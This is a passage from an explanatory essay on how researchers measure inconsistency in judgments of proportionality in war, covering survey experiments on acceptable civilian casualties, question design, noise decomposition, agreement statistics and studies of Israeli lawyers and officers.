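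Most respondents had no clear view of how important the attack was to the coalition's military success, and many said they could not know. This partly supports Blank, Corn and Jensen, who argued that outsiders often cannot see the military advantage. But the respondents might still be able to weigh an advantage if someone told them what it was. When Dill asked whether killing civilians could be legitimate in pursuing a legitimate war aim, 69 of the 77 who answered said yes, and one explained, "I would sacrifice my sons for peace, but their purpose is not peace."

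That answer is about the purpose of the whole war, but the legal rule covers only the military advantage of the particular attack. A case written for civilians therefore has to state that advantage and ask them to ignore whether the war is just.

### What the case tells people, and what they fill in

Every added detail makes a case more realistic but also gives respondents something else to disagree about. If a researcher tells 20 officers that enemy reinforcements are approaching, some will expect them within the hour and others the next day, so their answers may differ even if they all weigh harm and advantage the same way. Leaving details out doesn't solve the problem, because respondents fill in the missing details themselves.

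Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, studied this in five experiments with 2,204 people. In the first, from 2016, 464 Americans read about a US pilot who could fire on a farmhouse in Iraq. The missile would kill an Islamic State fighter known for making chemical weapons, along with a second person in the house. The researchers varied only their description of that person:

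| The second person in the farmhouse | Said the pilot should fire |
|---|---|
| An innocent farmer | 24.2% |
| Someone about whom nothing is known | 58.5% |
| Another Islamic State soldier | 77.9% |

When people did not know who the bystander was, more than twice as many endorsed the strike as when they knew he was innocent. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with Americans in 2020.

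In a follow-up with 93 people, 61 percent thought the unidentified person was a member of Islamic State. The average estimate of the chance of this was 71 percent among those who wanted to fire and 46 percent among those who refused. In effect, the first group expected the missile to kill 0.29 civilians and the second group 0.54, so at least part of their disagreement was about who was in the house. Some people may have decided to fire and then found a belief to justify it, a possibility Danielson and colleagues also raise.

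The effect was weaker in Britain. Only 32.5 percent of the British participants who read about an unidentified bystander endorsed the strike, which was not significantly different from the share who endorsed it in any other version of the story. The doubling may therefore hold only for Americans, and perhaps only for this particular story.

Under the law, ignorance should not have made the strike easier to justify. An attacker must presume that people in a target house are civilians unless there is conclusive evidence to the contrary, as Provost and Wijenayake explain in *Collateral kids* (2024). A researcher could remind respondents of this or state the probability outright. In another experiment, Danielson and colleagues told participants the chance that the bystander belonged to Islamic State, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten across 11 versions. Everyone who read the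 same version had the same odds, but they still disagreed. About four in ten endorsed the strike when the chance was 50 percent, and about a quarter did when it was 40 percent. These figures are rough because only 297 people were spread over the 11 versions.

Even when a case gives an exact number of civilians, such as eight, one respondent may picture a family and another a group of men. Provost and Wijenayake imagine a strike on a house with eight people inside, and ask what changes if six of them turn out to be young children at a birthday party. They interviewed ten current or former members of five countries' armed forces and found that nobody was indifferent to the presence of children. They also quote Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli military, who asked, "Does one child equal one dead grownup, or does he equal five grownups?" They argue that the law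 itself gives a child's life more weight, whereas nearly all the Quebec experts thought every civilian life counts the same.

Vivid details and the type of weapon can also affect people's judgments. A preprint version of *What I don't know can hurt you* reported that support for the bombing fell when the description included a photograph of the bystander and some family history. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026), a survey experiment on Americans, found that expected civilian casualties had the strongest influence on support for a strike and that effectiveness mattered too, but that respondents also relied heavily on the type of weapon. If only one of two cases includes a photograph or names a notorious weapon, a researcher may mistake the effect of that detail for a difference in how people value lives.

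### Yes or no, a rating, or a number

A yes-or-no question is closest to the decision an officer has to make, but it shows only whether the number of civilian deaths in the case is above or below L, the largest number a person would accept for a given advantage.

Suppose ten people would accept a strike only up to limits of 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 50 expected deaths. If a researcher asks about a strike with one expected death, nine of them accept it. At 8 deaths they split five to five, and at 60 all ten refuse. How much they appear to agree therefore depends on the number the researcher picks.

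The choice of verb also affects what a question measures. Danielson and colleagues asked whether the pilot "should" fire, but the proportionality rule determines only which attacks are forbidden, so someone who thinks a strike is lawful may still answer no. A yes alone also doesn't show whether the person was reluctant. In their first experiment, people who endorsed the bombing were less comfortable with their decision than people who rejected it (averages of 4.6 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale).

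A rating scale captures such differences of degree, but people use it differently. Two officers may both accept at most 5 deaths and agree that a strike that would kill 12 is excessive, yet one rates its acceptability 1 out of 7 and the other, who dislikes using the ends of scales, rates it 3. Researchers also can't tell from a rating of 3 where "excessive" begins unless they label that point on the scale.

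Danielson and colleagues usually reached the same conclusions from ratings as from yes-or-no answers. The British experiment was an exception. In it, they also measured support for "total war", the belief that an enemy's whole population is a legitimate target. After they controlled for this support, the bystander's identity still predicted whether people said yes, but no longer clearly predicted their ratings.

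Asking for the largest acceptable number of deaths measures L directly. Elad-Strenger and colleagues used this format in most of their studies, asking about a strike on a military headquarters in a populated area. Petrova (2026) reports in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* that they also asked how many deaths participants thought were unavoidable. The second question is useful because a person who answers 50 to the first may be fairly tolerant of civilian deaths, or may simply believe that nobody could destroy the headquarters with fewer.

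Asking for a number is problematic because some people give enormous ones. Bruneau and Kteily (2017), in *The enemy as animal*, surveyed 521 Israelis in August 2014, during a war in Gaza. They described a wounded Israeli soldier whose comrades could save him only by firing a mortar shell into a crowded neighbourhood, and asked for the maximum acceptable number of Palestinian civilian casualties. Participants could answer from 0 to 1,000, and 49.9 percent chose 1,000. The median was 990 and the mean 575.

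An answer of 1,000 is hard to interpret. One mortar shell could hardly harm that many people, so many participants were probably not describing a realistic limit. Some may have meant that no number was too high, and others may have been expressing anger or loyalty in the middle of a war. The mean also depends heavily on the cap. If the cap had been 10,000 and the same people had chosen it, the mean would have been about 5,070. The mean also doesn't show that a quarter of the sample gave 26 or fewer.

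A researcher can reduce this problem by offering "no limit" as a separate answer and by reporting medians. Among the ten people above, the mean limit is 11.8 and the median is 6.5. If the most permissive person says 1,000 instead of 50, the mean jumps to 106.8 while the median stays at 6.5.

Figures in the question can also pull answers towards them, an effect called anchoring that psychologists have found even in judges. A cap of 1,000 on answers may make several hundred seem moderate. If respondents read that 12 deaths are expected and are then asked for the maximum they would accept, many will probably answer close to 12. Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning respondents to see a figure of 5 or 50. If those who see 50 name much higher limits, the figure has influenced them.

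A series of yes-or-no questions is probably the best compromise. The researcher presents the same strike several times, with 3, 6, 12, 25 and 50 expected deaths in random order, and puts other cases in between. Someone who accepts 3 and 6 but rejects the rest has a limit of at least 6 and below 12, and never had to invent a number. The researcher can also identify anyone who rejects 6 deaths but accepts 12. The series takes longer, though, and the range of figures may anchor the answers.

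### One case, rewritten

Here is a case of the kind that Blank, Corn and Jensen criticised:

> An air force bombs an enemy communications post in a city. Twelve civilians die. Was the attack proportionate?

Respondents have to guess what the post was for, whether anyone foresaw the deaths and whether another weapon would have spared the civilians. The version below includes those details. It also states the uncertainty, because one person may read "12 expected deaths" as a certainty and another as a small risk of a massacre. The average is still 12, since 0.8 × 12 + 0.1 × 24 = 12.

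> You must decide whether to approve an air strike on a building that the enemy uses only for military radio. Please treat the following as the best estimates available before the strike. There is a 90 percent chance that the strike will silence the enemy's radio for 24 hours, which would let your army cross a river tomorrow instead of next week, and a 10 percent chance that it will achieve nothing. You expect to lose the same number of soldiers whether or not you approve the strike. The only people at risk are adult civilians who live next door. There is an 80 percent chance that 12 of them will die, a 10 percent chance that 24 will die and a 10 percent chance that none will. These chances are the same whether or not the radio goes silent. You expect no other injuries and no serious damage to homes. No other weapon, time or target would bring the same advantage with less harm to civilians.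 The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Leaving aside whether the war itself is just, would the expected harm from this strike be excessive? Answer yes or no.

Commanders never get estimates this precise, so the answers will not show how well someone would decide in battle. People may still disagree about how much crossing the river six days earlier is worth, or how much to fear the 10 percent chance of 24 deaths, but those disagreements are part of the weighing. Some respondents will not believe the figures. The researcher can identify them by asking afterwards how many deaths they actually expected, and analyse their answers separately.

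## Calculating how inconsistent the judgments are

When several people have judged the same strikes, a researcher can calculate how much their judgments differ. She can also find out whether some are stricter overall or whether they disagree about which strikes can justify more deaths. The method comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

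### Error with and without a right answer

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, restate the book's main formula for doctors who plan radiation treatment:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The five estate agents' errors can serve as a check. In thousands of euros, they were −10, 10, 20, 30 and 50, and their squares average 800. The bias was 20, and its square is 400. The noise is calculated from how far each guess was from the agents' own average instead of from the sale price. Those differences were −30, −10, 0, 10 and 30, and their squares also average 400. Adding this to the squared bias gives 800, the average squared error.

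The noise would still be 20,000 euros if the house never sold, because only the bias depends on the price. Kahneman made the same point about organizations in Nesterak's interview, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, and recommended a "noise audit", which means giving people who do the same job the same realistic case, asking each for a precise answer and looking at the spread. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the audit found a difference of about 55 percent.

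Forecasts of deaths can be noisier than that. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* (2026) asked seven experts about the danger that several diseases posed to sihek, a rare kingfisher, after release. The questions included how many extra birds would die in the first year. Two experts' best guesses differed by 94 to 151 percent on average, depending on the disease. A second round of estimates did not reliably reduce the noise, which rose for nine of the 20 quantities and fell for seven.

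Kahneman mainly had in mind an organization that wants its members to judge alike, as an army might want its duty officers to. A sample of civilians, or of officers from several allied countries, fits that description less well, because the law may allow their differences and nobody may want to remove them. The calculation is the same in either case, but calling the variation "noise" implies that someone would prefer less of it.

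### Three officers and three strikes

Suppose three officers state the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept in each of three strikes. The figures in brackets are the base-2 logarithms of their answers, which count how many times one must double 1 to reach the answer, so 8 deaths is 3 doublings.

| Officer | Strike 1 | Strike 2 | Strike 3 | Average in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
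| A | 2 (1) | 1 (0) | 4 (2) | 1 |
| B | 2 (1) | 8 (3) | 32 (5) | 3 |
| C | 16 (4) | 64 (6) | 32 (5) | 5 |
| Average in doublings | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The book splits system noise, the total variation among people who judge the same cases, into two parts:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from differences in how strict the officers are in general. Their averages are 1, 3 and 5 doublings, and the overall average is 3, so the level variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67.

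Pattern noise is the variation that remains after allowing for each officer's strictness. Officer A is two doublings stricter than average, and strike 2 has an average limit of 3 doublings, so A's expected limit for that strike is 1 doubling, or two deaths. A actually said one death, which is one doubling lower. Six of the nine answers miss their expected value by one doubling and the other three match it, so the pattern variance is 6/9 = 0.67. This variance reflects a real disagreement about targets, since A gives strike 2 the lowest limit of the three strikes and C gives it the highest.

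The two parts add up to a system variance of 3.33 (the rounded figures give 3.34). Its square root is 1.83 doublings, so an officer's limit typically differs from the average for that strike by a factor of about 3.5.

The strikes differ much less. Their averages are 2, 3 and 4 doublings, which gives a variance of 0.67 out of a total of 4.00. Knowing which officer gave one of the nine numbers would therefore help someone guess it far more than knowing which strike it was for.

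The strike variance happens to equal the pattern variance here, but the two must stay separate because people *should* give different answers to different strikes. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) initially mixed the two in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, which audited questions used to test AI. Their first formula for pattern noise measured how much the average answer varied from question to question. They noticed that if everyone agrees on which 60 of 100 sentences are plausible, the formula gives 0.49 even though there is no disagreement.

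Separating level noise from pattern noise also helps an army decide how to reduce the inconsistency. Suppose training made A four times more permissive and C four times stricter, so that all three officers had the same average. The level noise would disappear, and the typical spread would shrink from 3.5-fold to about 1.8-fold. The officers would still disagree about which strikes justify the most deaths, and a general instruction to be stricter or more lenient would not change that. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, though it is smaller in this example.

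All these variances come from dividing by three, the number of answers for each strike, so they describe only these three officers. Estimating the variation across a whole officer corps would mean dividing by two instead, which would raise the system variance to 5.00. With only three people, that estimate would still be very uncertain.

We can't determine who is right from these calculations. If the correct limits were 4, 8 and 16 deaths, the officers would have no bias as a group, and their mean squared error would be 3.33. If the correct limits were 2, 4 and 8, the officers would be one doubling too permissive on average, and the error would be 1 + 3.33 = 4.33. The noise is 3.33 in both cases, so we can't use the table to distinguish between them.

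### Why count in doublings

Measured in doublings, the gap between 32 and 64 deaths is the same as the gap between 1 and 2, because in both cases one officer accepts twice as many deaths as the other. In ordinary numbers, the first gap is 32 times as large. Using doublings keeps the most permissive answers from dominating the measure of disagreement, but it does not imply that the extra 32 deaths matter less. In ordinary numbers, C's answer of 64 alone accounts for 52 percent of the system variance, compared with 30 percent in doublings.

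Very high answers are a predictable problem. *Noisy Law* (Sunstein, 2025) explains that when people answer on a scale with no upper end and no reference point, such as dollars of damages, their answers scatter widely and a few are enormous, even when there is no reason to think they disagree about anything meaningful. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) reports an experiment in which people judged how severely to punish companies over harmful products. Their answers were fairly uniform on a scale from 0 to 6 but erratic in dollars.

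So A and C may find strike 1 equally troubling but attach different numbers to that feeling. This probably explains less of the disagreement about deaths than about dollars, because an officer's limit is supposed to describe what he would do. If C means what he says, he would approve strike 1 with ten expected deaths and A would refuse it. A researcher can check by asking both officers whether they would approve or refuse the strike at several death tolls. If the gap between them shrinks, part of it came from differences in how they put numbers on their judgments.

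Zero has no logarithm, so an officer who would accept no deaths cannot go into the table. Some researchers add 1 to every answer first, but that doubles an answer of 1 and barely changes an answer of 64. It is more honest to report how many people said zero, and how many said "no limit", next to the variance for everyone else. A series of yes-or-no questions at 3, 6, 12, 25 and 50 deaths works well with logarithms because each number is roughly double the one before.

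### Agreement on yes-or-no answers

Researchers who have only yes-or-no answers usually report an agreement coefficient. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares two people and allows for the fact that they would sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two officers judge 100 strikes. They both call 45 excessive, they both accept another 45, and they disagree on the remaining ten, with each officer calling five excessive that the other accepts. They agree on 90 percent of the strikes. Each calls half of the strikes excessive, so if they had answered at random in those proportions, they would have agreed half of the time. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

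The same two officers then judge 100 mostly easy strikes. They both accept 90 and again split on ten, five each way, but there is no strike that both call excessive. They still agree on 90 percent. But each now accepts 95 strikes, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa falls to (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, which makes their agreement appear slightly worse than chance.

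Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) includes a similar case with a negative kappa. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), the paradox tends to appear once one of the two answers is correct for more than about 60 percent of cases, so even a moderately unbalanced test can produce it.

The low number does reflect real disagreement. Between them, the two officers called ten strikes excessive, but they did not agree on any of the ten, so there is no evidence that they would recognize the same unlawful attack. But a reader who sees only −0.05 will probably overestimate how often they disagreed.

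Krippendorff's alpha divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. It is more flexible than kappa because it can be calculated for any number of people and when answers are missing, and it can treat limits of 2 and 64 as further apart than limits of 2 and 4. For the two sets of strikes, alpha is 0.80 and −0.05, almost the same as kappa. If both officers accept every strike, they agree perfectly, but both formulas divide zero by zero and give no result.

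For numerical answers, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases. For the three officers it is 0.67 / 4.00 = 0.17, or 0.09 with the usual correction for small samples. This measure is also misleading when the answers are nearly all alike. Suppose A answers 8, 8 and 8, B answers 8, 8 and 16, and C answers 8, 16 and 8. The typical spread is now only about 1.3-fold, yet the uncorrected correlation drops to 0.14, because the strikes hardly differ and even a little disagreement makes up most of the variance.

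Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that calculates chance agreement differently from kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013) tested both on clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. Four pairs of clinicians agreed on schizoid personality disorder in 88 to 100 percent of cases, but the lowest kappa among them was 0.565. AC1 for the same pair was 0.757. On a common verbal scale, the first value means "moderate" agreement and the second "substantial", though *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns that the scale was made for kappa and does not suit AC1.

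AC1 would be 0.89 for the mostly easy strikes. That is closer to what most people mean by agreement, but it doesn't show that the officers never objected to the same strike. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) describes the paradox as a problem for all measures like kappa, so switching between them doesn't help much. Researchers should publish the four counts (90, 0, 5 and 5 in this example) with whichever coefficient they choose, and include enough hard cases for both answers to come up often.

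### Asking the same person twice

Officer A's limit for strike 2 was lower than his general strictness would predict. He may have a settled view of that kind of target, or he may have slept badly. We cannot tell which from a single round of answers, so Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count occasion noise, such as the effect of bad sleep, as part of pattern noise unless the same people judge the same cases more than once.

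To separate occasion noise from lasting differences between people, the researcher repeats the cases on another day, mixed in with new ones so that people are less likely to remember their earlier answers. She takes each person's two limits for a strike, finds the difference in doublings and squares it. The occasion variance is half the average squared difference, because both answers contain occasion noise. If a large panel has a pattern variance of 1.00 and an average squared difference of 0.60, occasion noise accounts for 0.30 of the variance, and lasting differences in how people see particular strikes account for the other 0.70. Someone in a harsh mood may be stricter about every case that day, so some occasion noise in a single session can be mistaken for level noise.

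Psychologists have repeated questions in this way for other moral choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers analysed responses from the 52 people who answered at least half the questions.

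Participants made their own usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on three pairs with an obvious answer, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three disputed pairs. Only five of the 52 participants were fully consistent on every pair.

This measure overstates people's consistency because it cannot fall below 50 percent. If someone makes their usual choice 86 percent of the time, their answers on two randomly chosen occasions will conflict 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

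Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they changed fewer than 2 percent of them. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They were least consistent when the two patients were nearly tied, based on the weight each participant's choices overall gave to waiting time, expected years of life and the other details.

An officer would presumably be least consistent about strikes close to his own limit, and these strikes are also the most useful for estimating that limit.

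Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also asked whether these changes were noise. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which could mean they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. A researcher who repeats strike scenarios should therefore also ask people why they changed their minds.

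Dilemmas in which someone has to die are closer to judgments of proportionality in war. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six stories, and asked them again six to eight days later. Participants changed 49 percent of their ratings, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. Reversals ranged from 8 to 20 percent depending on the story.

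The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66. An earlier team found the same correlation and called its participants' judgments "highly consistent", which shows how much the choice of statistic can affect the impression. The 14 percent here is the rate of conflict between two occasions. The comparable kidney figure is roughly 24 percent, because the 14 percent in the kidney data is the share of answers that departed from a person's usual choice. Even this comparison is loose, because people using the seven-point scale could move to "neither" without that counting as a reversal.

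The participants in all three studies were members of the public with nothing at stake. Trained officers may be more consistent, but finding out requires having them judge the same hypothetical strikes more than once.

### Checks that need no answer key

Some pairs of answers cannot both be right, whatever the correct limit L is. For example, an officer might accept a strike with 12 expected civilian deaths but reject the same strike with 6. The dominance test detects such contradictions. An officer fails it by judging an attack less acceptable when its expected civilian harm is lower or its military advantage is higher, and all else is equal.

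The test also works for stated limits. Suppose strike 2 were identical to strike 1 except that it silenced the enemy's radio for two days instead of one. A would fail the test because A's limit fell from two deaths to one, while B and C would pass. The test would not show which of A's answers was mistaken, and the cause might be occasion noise rather than a confused view of the target. Comparing the failure rate with how often people contradict themselves on exact repeats helps to distinguish these two causes.

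The versions of a case should be identical except for the number of deaths. If the version with 6 deaths mentions children and the version with 12 does not, a respondent may have a good reason to reject the first attack and accept the second.

Passing proves little by itself, because someone who accepts every strike always passes, however many people would die. Random answers to a series of five death tolls have a 6 in 32 chance of passing, or about 19 percent.

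Researchers can also change a detail that should not matter, such as the name of the operation or the order of two paragraphs, and see whether the answer changes. Some people would have changed their answer anyway, so the researchers need a comparison group that sees the identical text twice. If 14 percent reverse themselves on identical text and 20 percent do so when the paragraphs are swapped, the order accounts for about 6 percentage points. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients and their details between repeats, so their figures may include some effect of order as well as occasion noise.

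The researcher should count individual reversals as well as comparing averages. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged moral dilemmas in either their own language or a foreign one. The language made no significant difference to what they decided, but the odds of reversing a decision were 2.24 times as high in the foreign language. In a multinational headquarters where many officers work in English as a second language, the overall approval rate could therefore look normal even if individual decisions were less stable.

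People have to agree beforehand that the detail being changed is irrelevant. An operation's name would work, because hardly anyone would defend a decision that depended on it. The victims' age would be a poor choice, because some lawyers think the law gives a child's life more weight, and respondents who changed their answer might be correctly applying the rule as they understand it.

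## What experiments with lawyers and officers found

At least two experiments have asked people with legal or military training to judge hypothetical attacks. In 2020 researchers compared academics, officers and ordinary citizens, and found that even the experts did not converge on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. An experiment published in 2016 covered only Israeli lawyers and one kind of attack, but it also recorded the lawyers' politics, which gives some idea of where the disagreement comes from.

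### Experts who understand the rule and still disagree

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people apply the proportionality rule reliably. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialize in the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens (Israel Democracy Institute, *Study Reveals*). They all read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

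The researchers looked for three things. Convergence means that people who read the same case give similar answers. Sensitivity means that their answers change when a legally relevant fact changes. For example, they accept more deaths when the target is more valuable. Robustness means that psychological biases have little effect on the answers.

A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose one officer would accept 2 civilian deaths to destroy a supply depot and 4 to destroy a headquarters, while another would accept 20 and 40. Both accept twice as many deaths for the headquarters, but their limits for each strike differ by a factor of ten. If every officer answered 10 for both targets, they would converge perfectly but show no sensitivity to the target's value.

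The academic experts and officers broadly responded to the relevant facts and understood the proportionality rule in the abstract, and they did both better than the lay respondents. But neither group's judgments converged as much as De Wijze and colleagues considered reasonable.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described what was missing as a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be", he told the Israel Democracy Institute. As a formula, this would be

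L = c × M

where L is the largest number of deaths a person would accept, M is the military value of the target and c is the coefficient. If the depot is worth 1 unit and the headquarters 2, the stricter officer has a coefficient of 2 and the more permissive one a coefficient of 20. Differences in c produce level noise. If the officers also disagreed about M, because one thought the headquarters was worth ten depots, that would add pattern noise. Sulitzeanu-Kenan called military value a subjective judgment too, so both kinds are probably present, but two scenarios are too few to show reliably how much each contributes.

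Americans and non-Americans also differed considerably in how much they agreed among themselves, and this was true of both academics and officers. A level of agreement measured in one army therefore may not hold in another.

Israeli officers also tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers. The only other officers in the sample were American, so Daniel Statman, a philosopher on the team, overstated the result when he told the institute that Israeli officers were far less tolerant than their "international counterparts". The survey asked about hypothetical attacks, so it doesn't show how either army fights, and it took place years before the war in Gaza that began in October 2023.

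The lay respondents performed poorly, which gives some support to the lawyers who objected to surveying the public. But ordinary Americans did respond to the relevant facts in the survey experiment *Too Brutal for War*. They preferred strikes with fewer civilian casualties even when those strikes were less likely to succeed, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* Laypeople may find it easier to say which strike is worse than to decide how many deaths a target is worth.

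### One plan in sixteen versions

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) reports an experiment that surveyed 331 Israeli legal experts in June and July 2013. Half were law graduates studying for a master's degree at five universities, and the rest worked in the public or private sector. Each read one plan for an Israeli aircraft to kill two members of Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian armed group, and judged whether the attack was proportionate.

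The researchers combined four versions of the reason for the attack with four versions of the danger to others to make 16 plans. In the plan with the weakest case for attacking, the two men had helped fire rockets two days earlier, injuring two civilians. The aircraft would hit their car, which might be carrying other passengers, in Gaza City, where the risk to bystanders was "considerable". In the plan with the strongest case, the men were commanders organizing a rocket attack expected within 24 hours, and a similar attack had recently killed three people. They could not be arrested, and they would be riding a motorcycle outside the city, where the risk to bystanders was not considerable.

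Since the researchers assigned the plans at random, they could estimate the effect of each change:

| Change to the plan | Change in share who judged it proportionate |
|---|---|
| The goal is to prevent rocket fire instead of punishing it | +20.0 points |
| The earlier, similar attack killed three people instead of injuring two | −1.2 points |
| The targets are commanders | +7.6 points |
| The plan says that arrest is impossible | +13.6 points |
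| The car is outside the city | +23.7 points |
| The men are on a motorcycle instead of in a car | +1.9 points |

Only the differences of 20.0 and 23.7 points are clearly larger than chance would produce, and the figure for arrest is borderline. Each comparison was between two groups of roughly 80 people, so by a rough calculation a difference had to reach about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. The lawyers may well have cared about the targets' rank even though the experiment didn't detect it.

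The result for the deadlier rocket attack is odd, because the harm that a strike prevents is a central part of the justification for it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues were also surprised, and suggested that the wording might explain it. The plan mentioned only how many people a *previous* attack had killed. Respondents who knew that such rockets land more or less at random may have seen no reason to expect more deaths next time. If so, they answered sensibly, given wording that didn't make clear that more was at stake.

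The researchers also applied a version of the dominance test, asking whether approval ever fell as the case for attacking got stronger. They concluded that it did not, although it fell once by 1.2 points, a drop too small to mean anything in a sample of this size. The test compared only group averages. Each participant judged only one plan, so the test could not show whether individuals contradicted themselves.

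A more valuable goal raised approval by a similar amount whether the danger to bystanders was high or low, though a difference may have gone undetected. Dill and Schubiger found a similar pattern among Americans and took it as a sign that people were not following the proportionality rule, but Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues regard it as consistent with the rule.

### Hawks, doves and the same facts

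The lawyers also placed themselves on a five-point scale from extreme right to extreme left. In Israel, a person's position on this scale mostly reflects how hawkish they are about the conflict with the Palestinians and neighbouring states. With the facts of the plan and the respondents' age, gender and religiosity held constant, 90.9 percent of hawks judged the plan proportionate, compared with 78.1 percent of centrists and 52.1 percent of doves. These figures exclude the few respondents at the two extremes.

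Approval differed by about 39 points between lawyers who were hawks and those who were doves. It also rose by about 39 points between the most dangerous version of the plan and the safest, which ruled out arrest, moved the attack out of the city and put the men on a motorcycle.

Hawks and doves nevertheless responded to the facts in much the same way. The researchers compared their responses using odds, because percentages are misleading when one group already approves of nearly everything. A hawk with a 90.9 percent chance of approving has odds of about 10 to 1, and a dove with a 52.1 percent chance has odds of about 1.1 to 1. If moving the car out of the city doubled the odds for both, the hawk's chance of approving would rise to 95.2 percent and the dove's to 68.5 percent. The dove would seem much more responsive, but only because the hawk's chance was already close to 100 percent.

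This difference seems to come more from people's starting points than from how they read the facts. The lawyers broadly agreed on what made a plan better or worse, but hawks accepted plans more readily. In terms of the formula, they seem to rank the plans the same way but use different coefficients.

One reason to be careful with this reading is statistical. The researchers compared the doves with the centre and the hawks combined, which weakened the contrast. Even so, the combined group's response to lower risk was about 29 percent smaller than the doves' on the log-odds scale. Chance could easily explain that gap, but a real difference of that size could also have gone undetected.

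The other reason is that the plans gave no numbers. A hawk may have pictured two men alone in the car, while a dove may have pictured a family in the back seat. Danielson and colleagues similarly found that Americans who wanted to fire were more likely to assume that an unidentified bystander was a fighter. If doves expected more deaths in every version of the plan, they would approve each version less often, which would look the same as a stricter attitude to killing. The experiment can't rule that out, because nobody asked the lawyers how many people they expected to die.

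Research on the general public makes it more plausible that people's values differ. In one study Petrova describes, conducted as the war between Israel and Hamas broke out in late 2023, the gap between left and right persisted despite strong national solidarity. People's moral values explained the gap better than their beliefs about what their political group expected of them.

The proportionality rule requires people to weigh lives against military advantage, and their politics may partly reflect how they do that. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues call political preferences "legally irrelevant", and a judge would certainly not cite them, but a dove who gives bystanders more weight than a hawk does is not obviously applying the rule worse. Without a known right answer, the 39 points measure disagreement and can't show which side is biased.

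Politics doesn't explain all of the disagreement either. At these approval rates, two doves who judged the same average plan would disagree about 50 percent of the time (2 × 0.521 × 0.479), slightly more often than a hawk and a dove (48 percent). Two hawks would disagree only 17 percent of the time. The plans probably fell close to many doves' limits and well within most hawks' limits, so the lower figure doesn't mean that hawks have more consistent views. With more dangerous plans, the hawks might have been the divided group. Women had about a third of the odds of approving that men with similar politics had, so a panel's gender balance could also shift its verdicts.

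### Whether a checklist helps

Before giving an overall rating, each lawyer answered yes or no to whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether it would do so with the least possible infringement of human rights, and whether the expected gain was in proportion to the infringement. The last question is closest to the proportionality rule in the law of war, but Israel's High Court had required the fuller analysis in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings.

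Requiring a plan to pass all four questions to count as proportionate lowered the approval rate, as any added requirement would. But it did not make the lawyers' verdicts more responsive to the facts or narrow the gap between hawks and doves, as the researchers had expected. If anything, politics mattered slightly less for the fourth question alone.

This is only moderate evidence against checklists. Every lawyer answered all the questions in the same order, so the experiment compared different ways of scoring one set of answers rather than people with and without a checklist. A checklist that made officers write down the expected deaths and the military gain might work better, because it could at least show where their forecasts differed.

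### What one answer per person leaves open

One answer from each lawyer is not enough to separate level noise from pattern noise. A lawyer who rejects the plan to bomb the car in Gaza City may reject nearly every strike, or only this one. The steady gap between hawks and doves suggests that some of the variation is level noise, but the differences between lawyers with the same politics cannot be divided into level noise and pattern noise.

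The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people's politics, as they did the plans. Hawks and doves may differ in military service, the news they follow or how much they trust intelligence reports, and any of these could explain part of the gap.

The answers had no real consequences in either experiment. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues think it plausible that in real life the facts would matter more and politics less, but they expect politics would still have an effect because the one they found was so large. They also warn that the effect of politics may be unusually strong in Israel, where people see counterterrorism as a matter of survival.

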